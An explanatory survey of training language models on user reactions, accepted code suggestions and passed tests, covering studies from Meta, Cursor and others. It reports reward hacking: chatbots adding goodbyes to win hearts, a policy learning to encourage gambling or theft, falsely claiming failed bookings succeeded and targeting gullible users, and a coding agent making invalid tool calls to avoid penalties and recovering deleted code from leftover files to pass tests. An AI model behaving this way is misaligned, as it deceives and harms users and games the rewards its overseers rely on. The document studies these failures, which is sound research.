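Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe a similar reward in far more detail in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can hold a finger on a message and add a heart, called a Love Reaction. About one message in a thousand gets one. The researchers chose hearts over thumbs partly because hearts better predicted whether a new user would still be active in the second week. When the share of first-day messages with a heart was ten percentage points higher, the odds of returning were 8% higher, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. This is only a correlation, and people who like the product may both add more hearts and return more often.

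To train a reward model, Han and colleagues labeled a response 1 if it had received a heart and 0 if it had not. They used a million examples and raised the share with hearts to 10%. At the natural rate, it takes about 100 million messages to collect 100,000 hearts. A Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters then learned to predict the label from the response and up to ten turns of conversation, using the cross-entropy loss for yes/no labels. However, a 0 here only means that the user did nothing. The probability that the model learns is a product:

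P(heart) = P(user likes the response) × P(user adds a heart, given that they like it).

A developer cares about the first factor, but the labels measure only the product of the two. The second factor varies a lot, since hearts are especially common in chats about companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and often come at the end of a conversation. Differences between topics do little harm because Meta trains the policy by sampling four responses to the same prompt and learning from the one that scores highest. Users' habit of adding a heart to a goodbye does more harm, because the policy can produce a goodbye in response to any prompt.

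On 5,000 later conversations, the reward model scored a response with a heart above one without a heart about 85% of the time. These responses came from different conversations, so the model may have partly been recognizing the topics in which people add hearts. A second test avoided this problem by using the same 10,000 prompts for ten earlier versions of the chatbot. The versions' average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in the rate of hearts in live tests. The reward model was poor at distinguishing factual from non-factual answers, and it sometimes penalized justified refusals. Filtering out unsafe examples barely reduced the bias against refusals, so the researchers kept those examples and relied on a separate safety reward.

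They also checked whether a reward model can learn to rank two answers to one prompt from labels on unrelated conversations. From each pair in a public Anthropic comparison dataset, they kept one response at random and labeled it 1 if it had won and 0 if it had lost. The resulting model was about 3% less accurate on new pairs than a Bradley–Terry model trained on the full pairs, and the gap shrank with more data. Like the split pairs used to test KTO, this is an easier test than learning from real user reactions.

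### The live test and the goodbyes

Han and colleagues trained three versions of Llama 3 70B with the same weights for helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3), but different weights for predicted hearts. They randomly assigned users to the versions, and each version received at least a million prompts.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on predicted hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
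| Hearts per million prompts, approximately | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on a test set | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase in the last column is very unlikely to be due to chance. The 9.7% increase is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.7% to 18.7%. This interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats prompts as independent even though one user can write many of them.

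The paper reports a 4% loss of helpfulness for the moderate version and 16% for the aggressive one. These percentages have no clear meaning, because the helpfulness model learned from comparisons, so the zero point of its scores is arbitrary. The score difference of 0.25 between the baseline and the aggressive version is easier to interpret. Under the Bradley–Terry model, it implies that an annotator would prefer the baseline's answer about 56% of the time.

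The policy also learned to exploit the reward, which researchers call *reward hacking*. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have a heart. The aggressive version repeatedly said goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish. Han and colleagues saw no repeated goodbyes from the moderate version, but its use of "bye" still nearly tripled. Both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

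Most of the visible change was in tone, which became more cheerful. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. For future work, the researchers suggest counting the heart reward only when a response also scores well on helpfulness. They do not report whether users who received the new versions returned more often, although return visits were part of the reason for choosing hearts.

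### Simulated users who reward harm

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) looked for more serious harm than needless goodbyes. They used simulated users because repeatedly deploying models trained on user feedback to real people would have been costly and ethically difficult.

The policy was Llama 3 8B Instruct, which had already been through safety training. In most experiments, a second copy of that model played the user and rated the policy's responses from 1 to 10. The researchers labeled the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth thumbs-down, and discarded the rest. They trained the policy on the labeled conversations with KTO, collected new conversations and repeated the process. The four settings gave the policy different ways to earn approval.

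| Setting | What the simulated user rewards | What the policy learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-like chat | support for a harmful wish | to encourage gambling, theft or drug use |
| Booking a ticket | a successful booking, although the booking tool always fails out of the user's sight | to claim success or discourage the trip |
| Advice about a risky action | a good experience after taking the risk | to leave out the dangers |
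| Political questions | agreement | to agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters learned it too.

In these first experiments, every user rewarded the harmful behaviour. For the therapy-like chats, Williams and colleagues then mixed in users who rewarded good advice. Background notes described the manipulable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when these users made up 2% of the total, the policy learned to encourage their harmful wishes while giving the other users appropriate advice.

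The way the researchers chose their labels may help explain why so few users were enough. They labeled the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations, or 6.25%, as thumbs-up. If the manipulable 2% of users give the highest ratings, they can supply almost a third of those examples. On a real product, a small group that reacts often would have the same disproportionate influence.

In further tests, half the users were manipulable, and the policy learned to target them without a note saying they were gullible. In one test, the only difference in the users' descriptions was whether they liked red or blue. In another, all users started with the same message, and the policy had to identify the manipulable ones from how the conversation continued. In this second test, it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with manipulable users and 20% of those with the others.

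### Attempts to prevent the harm

Williams and colleagues first mixed ordinary safety data into each round of training. This reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly, even when safety data made up 75% of the mix. But it improved the models' scores on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity, so a developer who relied on those tests could have concluded that the problem was solved. The tests were also poor at detecting the behaviour, since the trained policy scored about the same as the original model when 2% of users were manipulable.

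Filtering worked better, though not reliably. A GPT-4o-mini judge removed conversations in which the policy behaved harmfully. In the booking setting, this stopped the policy from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. Instead, the policy learned to talk users out of booking, for instance by mentioning the weather at their destination, and the judge often failed to recognize this as a problem. In the therapy-like and political settings, the judge caught most of the clearly harmful conversations, but the policy still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained.

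The experiments show that this kind of training can produce manipulation, but not how often it would happen with real users. The researchers acknowledge that it is unrealistic for a booking tool to always fail, or for risky actions to usually turn out to be enjoyable. The result for 2% of users makes the argument depend less on the simulation being realistic on average, because only a small minority of users has to reward harmful answers.

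### Who reacts, and what silence means

Few users rate answers. *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that 1–3% of users are willing to give explicit feedback, and describes their opinions as often extreme. Written reactions are more common, but most are complaints. For *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o classified the user messages in WildChat, a collection of more than a million ChatGPT conversations. Only 1.25% of the messages expressed praise or satisfaction, while 26.5% repeated a request with a correction or more detail.

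People who give praise may also want something that the developer does not. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found that prompts followed by praise were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen ones. In the examples they read, users tended to praise the model for answering inappropriate requests. Many praised prompts in LMSYS, a collection of conversations from Chatbot Arena, were attempts to get around the model's safety training, but in WildChat, which is closer to everyday use, praised prompts were on average the best written.

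Selection can reverse a result. For example, suppose 10,000 users see a candid answer to a question and another 10,000 see a flattering one. Satisfied users are more likely to press thumbs-up after flattery, and 5% of dissatisfied users press thumbs-down after either answer.

| | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied users | 8,000 | 6,000 |
| Thumbs-up | 80 (1% of satisfied users) | 180 (3% of satisfied users) |
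| Thumbs-down | 100 | 200 |
| Thumbs-up as a share of all ratings | 44% | 47% |

The flattering answer gets the better rating even though it satisfies fewer people. Collecting more ratings would only make this wrong result more precise. Counting users who give no rating as negative labels, as Meta did, makes the error worse, because only 0.8% of the users who saw the candid answer gave it a thumbs-up, compared with 1.8% of those who saw the flattering one. BCO's density ratio cannot help either, because it corrects for differences between prompts, and both answers respond to the same prompt.

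If a developer knew how likely each kind of user was to react to each kind of answer, they could give more weight to rare reactions. A log of reactions alone does not contain this information. Asking a random sample of users for a rating would provide some of it, although people can ignore the request.

### Thanks for a failed task

Even if every user reacted, approval would not always mean that an answer had helped. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) tested this with two small Qwen3 models that worked on simulated tasks by day and trained at night on the attempts that seemed successful. A separate model classified the user's reaction as approval, disapproval or unclear. Silence counted as unclear, and the policy learned nothing from it.

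In an online shopping task, the simulated users knew whether they had received the right product, but some were polite about failures. One version of the reaction reader classified this politeness as approval, and three of the five models trained with it collapsed. An improved version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. For two weeks, four of the five models trained with it stayed close to the results of training on true outcomes, but they later declined because clear approval was scarce.

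Reading reactions more accurately did not help in a customer-service task, because customers could not check whether the agent had changed their booking or account. The reader correctly recognized their thanks, but 80% of the attempts it passed on for training had failed. The ticket buyers in the experiments by Williams and colleagues could not check the outcome either. A developer could avoid such errors by checking the outcome directly, for example in the booking database, or by asking users again once they know the result.

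### Which faults comparisons share

Some of these problems come from point-wise labels, some from voluntary feedback, and some from using approval as the goal. Comparisons completely remove only the problems that come from point-wise labels.

| Problem | Reaction to one answer | User's choice between two answers | Paid annotator's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generous users or easy topics raise ratings | yes | no | no |
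| Silence can look like a verdict | yes | no, a skipped choice can be left out | no |
| The people who respond are not typical users | yes | yes | yes, for a different reason |
| People approve of answers that do not help them | yes | yes | yes |
| The policy can tailor its behaviour to the person judging it | yes | yes | usually not |

Asking users to choose between two answers also avoids much of the problem in the flattery example, because the same person sees both the flattering answer and the candid one. But if people who enjoy flattery are more likely to make a choice, flattering answers will still win too often.

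Comparing two responses does not help a user who cannot check the facts. A user choosing between "your ticket is booked" and "the booking failed" would probably choose the first, even if it is false. OpenAI's trial of the GPT-4o update included side-by-side choices, and the company still saw no reason to stop the release. Tripathi and colleagues also found that flattery swayed model judges more in comparisons than in point-wise ratings, though people may behave differently.

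Paid annotators can also be persuaded and can miss errors, but the policy usually knows nothing about the individual who will judge its answer. Williams and colleagues point out that it can therefore learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. Their experiments did not include comparisons, but they obtained similar results with a method that trains only on the best-rated conversations, which suggests that the problem comes from what users reward and not from KTO.

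### The case for using reactions

User reactions cost almost nothing to collect, and they concern tasks people actually brought to the model. Jin and colleagues scored data sets by how much their requests differ from one another. WildChat scored 0.865, compared with 0.751 for Anthropic's HH-RLHF and 0.848 for HelpSteer2. The small lead over HelpSteer2 is unsurprising, because most of its prompts also came from real ChatGPT conversations. Annotated data can therefore cover real requests too, but someone has to pay for each new label, while reactions keep arriving as users and their tasks change.

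Reward models trained on user reactions can perform well. *WildReward* (2026) trained models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on feedback from real conversations, without preference pairs, and reports that they outperformed conventional reward models with 70 billion parameters. They did particularly well on tests of correctness, perhaps because users complain about long answers that turn out to be wrong. Meta's correlation of 0.95 also supports using reactions to evaluate new models, at least those not trained on the same signal.

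Users complain more often than they praise, so DRIFT builds its preference pairs from complaints. In its data, labeled by GPT-4, 12% of conversations contained dissatisfaction and 5% satisfaction. The loser of each pair is the answer a user complained about, and the winner is a new answer that the policy generates with the complaint as input. Training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on about 4,000 examples with DPO raised its score on WildBench, a test based on real user requests, from 48.7 to 51.1. A rival method that used praised answers as winners lowered the score to 37.9. The praised answers came from older ChatGPT models and may have been worse than what Qwen could already write, so this result does not prove that complaints are more informative than praise.

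### Learning from what users write next

Users who complain in writing often say what was wrong, which a thumbs-down does not show. Jin and colleagues had a model revise answers that users had criticized, and trained it to prefer the revisions to the originals. They also tried this on mathematics, with simulated users who pointed out which step was wrong. Average accuracy on four reasoning tests rose from 26.5% to 31.8%.

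Liu and colleagues report that rewarding praised answers and penalizing criticized ones can make a model worse. They instead had a stronger model use the content of the complaints to write new answers, and trained on those. This helped on the short questions in MT-Bench but not on the longer, more complex requests in WildBench. Part of the difficulty is detecting the feedback. GPT-4o-mini was right only 55% of the time when it had to classify every user message as positive feedback, negative feedback or neither.

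Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, avoid classifying messages altogether. They take a response y to a prompt x and show the same model the user's next message, o. For each token y_i, they calculate

A_i = log π(y_i | x, o, earlier tokens) − log π(y_i | x, earlier tokens).

If the next message makes a token less likely, A_i is negative and training lowers that token's probability. For example, a user asks for only "yes" or "no", receives a full sentence and complains. The complaint makes the extra words less likely, so training discourages them and can leave the probability of "yes" unchanged. The feedback still concerns a single response, but it gives each token its own signal, while a thumbs-down gives the whole response one label.

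The researchers trained four models on about 14,000 WildChat conversations, and most of the gains were small. Qwen3-8B's adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 49.3% to 51.9%. Qwen3-4B improved more, from 37.9% to 46.1%, but its score on the difficult mathematics and coding prompts of Arena Hard fell from 9.0 to 7.8. Of the roughly 20,000 conversations in the original collection, some 6,000 ended after the first answer. Those conversations provide no training signal, whether or not the user was satisfied with the answer.

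## Accepted suggestions and passed tests in coding tools

Coding tools produce two point-wise signals, accepted suggestions and passed tests, without requiring anyone to give an opinion. Both have a clearer meaning than a thumbs-up. A programmer who accepts a suggested line of code puts it into her own program, and a program that passes its tests has done what the tests check.

### The reward for a suggestion

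Cursor is a code editor with a feature called Tab, in which a model predicts the next change to the code whenever the user types a character or moves the cursor. The editor may show this prediction, and the user accepts it by pressing the Tab key. SpaceX bought the company in August 2026 and, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026), renamed the product Grok Build in November.

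Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describes how the company trains the Tab model on its users' reactions. In a simplified version, the reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 if the model shows nothing. If the user would accept a suggestion with probability p, the expected reward for showing it is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

The expected reward for showing the suggestion is therefore positive only if p is above 25%. Rewards of 1 − t and −t would put the threshold at t. Cursor's actual reward also accounts for the size of the suggestion and for jumps to other places in the code.

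A single threshold caused errors in the earlier worked example, where every prompt needed an answer. It makes more sense here because the model can always withhold a suggestion, and an unwanted suggestion is about equally distracting whether the surrounding code is easy or hard to predict.

When two suggestions are both above the threshold, training still favors the one that users accept more often. Suppose that in a given situation the model shows suggestion A 40% of the time, suggestion B 40% of the time and nothing 20% of the time. Users accept A with probability 60% and B with probability 30%, so the expected rewards are 0.35 for A, 0.05 for B and 0 for nothing, with an average of 0.16. Training makes A more likely and the other two options less likely, even though B's expected reward is positive.

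This only works if the suggestions come from the current model. After each update, Cursor has to release the new version to users and collect their reactions before it can calculate the next update. Jain says this cycle takes 1.5 to 2 hours. The model handles more than 400 million requests a day, so even a short cycle yields a lot of data.

An alternative is to leave the model unchanged and filter its suggestions, which can hide bad ones but can't improve what the model writes. Jain cites a 2022 analysis that found that GitHub Copilot, a rival tool, calculated a score from eleven features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. Copilot showed nothing if the score was below 15%.

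According to Cursor's own figures, the new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both are relative changes over the same number of requests, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and saw fewer unwanted ones. In that case, either users had almost never accepted the kind of suggestions the new model withheld, or the remaining suggestions improved. Jain doesn't give the original acceptance rate or a margin of error.

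### Why there is no second suggestion to compare

Cursor's Tab feature shows one suggestion at the cursor, because reading a second would take up time the tool is supposed to save. Cursor also cannot try an alternative afterwards, because the code changes as soon as the user accepts the suggestion or types something else. Another user is unlikely to have exactly the same code with the cursor in the same place, so each situation yields one suggestion and one label.

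A developer could build a pair by treating the code the user typed instead of the suggestion as the winner. But the user may have typed something equivalent before noticing the suggestion, or may have moved on to a different task.

A rejection can also be hard to identify. *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, from the documentation for the open-source training framework RLinf, describes an imitation of Cursor's method. Its editor plugin records a rejection if the user makes another edit or does not press Tab within ten seconds, so it records one even when the user has looked away and not read the suggestion. Even so, a missing Tab press is less ambiguous than a missing heart in a chat, because a programmer who wants the suggestion has to press Tab to get it.

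### What acceptance leaves out

Acceptance measures whether a suggestion looked useful when it appeared. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that the company first tried to maximize Copilot's acceptance rate, then realized that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. For example, if users accept a closing bracket 90% of the time and a 120-character function 40% of the time, Cursor's simplified reward averages 0.65 for the bracket and 0.15 for the function. Yet the function saves an average of 48 keystrokes per suggestion, compared with about one for the bracket.

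Users may also delete code they have accepted. GitHub therefore began to count the characters users accept and keep, and reports that a newer model raised this number by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%. An early version of the model, trained by reinforcement learning, wrote completions that were too long and full of comments, so GitHub added a penalty for unnecessary commentary.

Cursor's coding agent edits code in response to written requests. In *Continually improving our agent harness*, Heule and Katz describe its "Keep Rate", the share of the agent's changes that remain in the user's code after fixed intervals. They use it to compare versions of the software around the model. Its drawback as a training reward would be that the label arrives late. If Cursor waited a day to see whether Tab's suggestions survived, a two-hour cycle would have produced twelve newer models in the meantime,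 and the data would no longer come from the current one.

Retention is weak evidence of quality if nobody reads the code. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* reports that, in Cursor's data, the share of developers who let agents commit code (save it to the project's history) without a manual step rose from 10% to around 40% in a month. Some of these developers may review the code later, but unreviewed code can remain in a project simply because nobody has looked at it.

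### When a neutral label becomes an escape

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor extended Tab's method to Composer, the model behind its agent. Cursor converts users' responses into rewards, updates the model, tests it and releases it, all in about five hours. In live comparisons, the agent's edits remained in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. The agent also responded 10.3% faster, which may itself have reduced complaints.

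Cursor gives Tab a reward of 0 for showing nothing, so that the model makes no suggestion when it is likely to fail. The same incentive caused a problem in Composer. Cursor originally discarded examples in which the model made an invalid call to a tool, such as a command for reading a file. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because these calls never led to a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting them as negative examples.

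Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it did not write. Some questions are useful, but the reward never gave Composer an incentive to stop asking, and its rate of edits would have fallen steeply if Cursor had not changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that models have a harder time cheating when real users judge the work, because users notice when a task isn't done. This argument applies to a missing edit, but much less to a hidden error in code that nobody reviews.

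### Passed tests and groups of programs

Tests can find some of the errors that users miss. A *verifiable reward* is a score that a program calculates by checking the response, for example by running code on inputs with known correct outputs.

Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes one way to create coding tasks for training. An agent removes a feature from a working codebase that has many tests, and the model being trained has to write the feature again. The tests for that feature supply the reward.

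GRPO and similar methods turn these point-wise labels into group-relative advantages by subtracting the group's mean label and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If a pass is labeled 1, a failure is labeled 0, and a share p of the group's programs pass, the advantage is √((1 − p)/p) for a pass and −√(p/(1 − p)) for a failure. The table lists the values for groups of eight programs.

| Programs that pass | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each failure |
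|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

When a developer can sample freely, a group baseline removes the need for PPO's second network and keeps up with the policy as it improves. It also lets failures affect training directly, whereas a failure with a raw score of 0 would contribute nothing to the update. Sampling eight attempts at a programming problem takes only computing time, but showing a user eight attempts at a Tab suggestion would interrupt them eight times.

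A group in which every program passes or every program fails gives no training signal. The missing signal matters mainly when all fail, because the policy then has more to learn. The pass/fail labels can still help the developer choose problems. Composer 2.5 began to solve most of its tasks during training, so Cursor selected and created harder ones as training continued. It used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as it had for Composer 2.

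A passed test also doesn't guarantee that the model solved the problem as intended. In one of the feature-deletion tasks, Composer 2.5 found a leftover cache file and worked out its format to recover the signature of a deleted function. In another, it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct an interface. Both solutions could pass the tests without demonstrating the skill the task was meant to teach.

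### Labels for single functions

A failed test applies to the whole program, even if only one line is wrong. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* introduces Step-KTOder, a method that adds labels for individual functions. It adapts an earlier method that labeled the steps of mathematical solutions. Functions are convenient units because a computer can run each one separately.

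The researchers prepared the labels in four steps:

1. A large coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, rewrote the known solution to each problem as several functions. The researchers kept the rewritten program only if it still passed the original tests.
2. The same model proposed test inputs for each function, and the rewritten solution supplied the correct outputs.
3. The model in training received the outline of the program with the functions' contents removed, and filled it in eight times.
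4. The computer tested each new function inside the known solution, with all the other functions left correct. It also ran the original tests on the complete new program.

Each function is labeled pass or fail, or has no label if it lacks a valid test. About 83% of the functions that could be tested had at least one valid test. For each problem, the researchers kept at most one passing and one failing program.

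The loss adds a function-level term to the KTO loss for the whole program:

L = L_program + λ_step · (1/n) Σ_i L_i.

Here n is the number of functions, and L_i is the KTO loss for function i, calculated from the log-ratio of only that function's tokens and a separate reference point. Functions without a label contribute nothing. The researchers set λ_step to 1 and β to 0.1, and used the function-level term only for programs with at least two labeled functions.

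### Which functions get credit or blame

Suppose a program has four functions. The first three pass their tests, but the fourth makes the whole program fail. A second program contains the same first three functions and passes. The table shows the push on each function's tokens in the first update, scaled so that KTO's push on a whole program is 1.

| Source of the push | Three correct functions, failing program | Faulty function, failing program | Same three functions, passing program |
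|---|---|---|---|
| Program label | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Function label | +0.25 | −0.25 | +0.25 |
| Total | −0.75 | −1.25 | +1.25 |

In the failing program, training at first makes even the correct functions less likely, because the function-level term is divided by four. Their net change is positive, at +0.50, only when the effect of the passing program is added. With program labels alone, the two programs' effects on these functions would cancel. The function labels therefore adjust the credit from the program label but don't replace it, at least early in training. Later, the curve in the KTO loss can flatten for the whole program while it is still steep for a single function, and the function label can then determine whether training makes that function more or less likely.

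The two kinds of label sometimes conflict. In one scheduling problem, a program passed the original tests even though one of its functions returned too small an answer for some inputs, a mistake that the function's own tests caught. When the researchers ignored such conflicts during training, most of the method's advantage over KTO disappeared.

A wrong function can also pass its tests. In one problem about matching pairs of shoes, the only valid test for the main function used an empty list, so a wrong function passed and only the program label revealed the error. Training on function labels alone did worse than ordinary KTO on the harder benchmarks.

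### Results of function labels

The researchers trained three coding models and one general model, Qwen2.5 7B. They trained each coding model for one pass through 6,573 to 11,440 examples. They evaluated the models using seven scores from four families of programming tests: HumanEval, MBPP, BigCodeBench and LiveCodeBench. The method and KTO performed nearly equally on the easier tests. The table gives the share of problems solved on the two hardest tests.

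| Model | Test | Before training | KTO | With function labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | BigCodeBench Hard | 5.4% | 6.1% | 6.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | BigCodeBench Hard | 10.1% | 11.5% | 12.8% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | BigCodeBench Hard | 10.8% | 12.2% | 12.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | BigCodeBench Hard | 13.5% | 15.5% | 16.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | LiveCodeBench | 5.2% | 5.2% | 5.6% |
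| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | LiveCodeBench | 10.0% | 11.6% | 12.7% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | LiveCodeBench | 12.7% | 12.7% | 13.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | LiveCodeBench | 13.4% | 13.8% | 14.2% |

The paper reports the first row as an 11.5% improvement over KTO, which is an increase of 0.7 percentage points. The BigCodeBench Hard scores in the table are multiples of 1/148, so the lead over KTO appears to be one extra problem for three of the models and two for the fourth. Function labels gave higher scores on both tests in all three training runs of the 3-billion-parameter model, with average leads of about 1.5 points. Random variation between runs is therefore unlikely to explain that model's leads, but all three runs used the same test problems.

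A repair experiment gives stronger evidence that the labels identify the faulty functions. The researchers took failing programs that had both passing and failing functions. When they replaced the failing functions with correct versions, 74.9% of the programs passed. Replacing the same number of randomly chosen functions repaired 32.9%, and replacing functions that had passed their tests repaired 1.2%.

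Running the tests also proved important. When GPT-5.4 mini predicted the results from the functions and their tests without running them, it recognized 94.1% of the failing functions but only 52.2% of the passing ones. Training the 3-billion-parameter model on its labels lowered the BigCodeBench Hard score to 9.5%, below the result with KTO alone. Labels that mark about half of the correct functions as faulty often penalize the policy for good code.

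The method only works on problems that divide into testable functions, which excludes many of the hardest competition problems. Preparing the data for the 3-billion-parameter model took about 78 GPU-hours, but other models can reuse most of the work.

Many mistakes by coding agents occur outside any function, such as calls to tools that don't exist. An agent may recover from such a call and finish the task after hundreds more, so the mistake barely affects the final reward. For Composer 2.5, Cursor inserted a short hint at the point of the mistake, such as a list of the available tools, and calculated the model's probabilities for that turn with the hint present. It then trained the model to move towards those probabilities without the hint. The method resembles learning from a user's next message, but the developer chooses the mistake and writes the correction. Cursor doesn't report how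 much the method contributed to the model's results.
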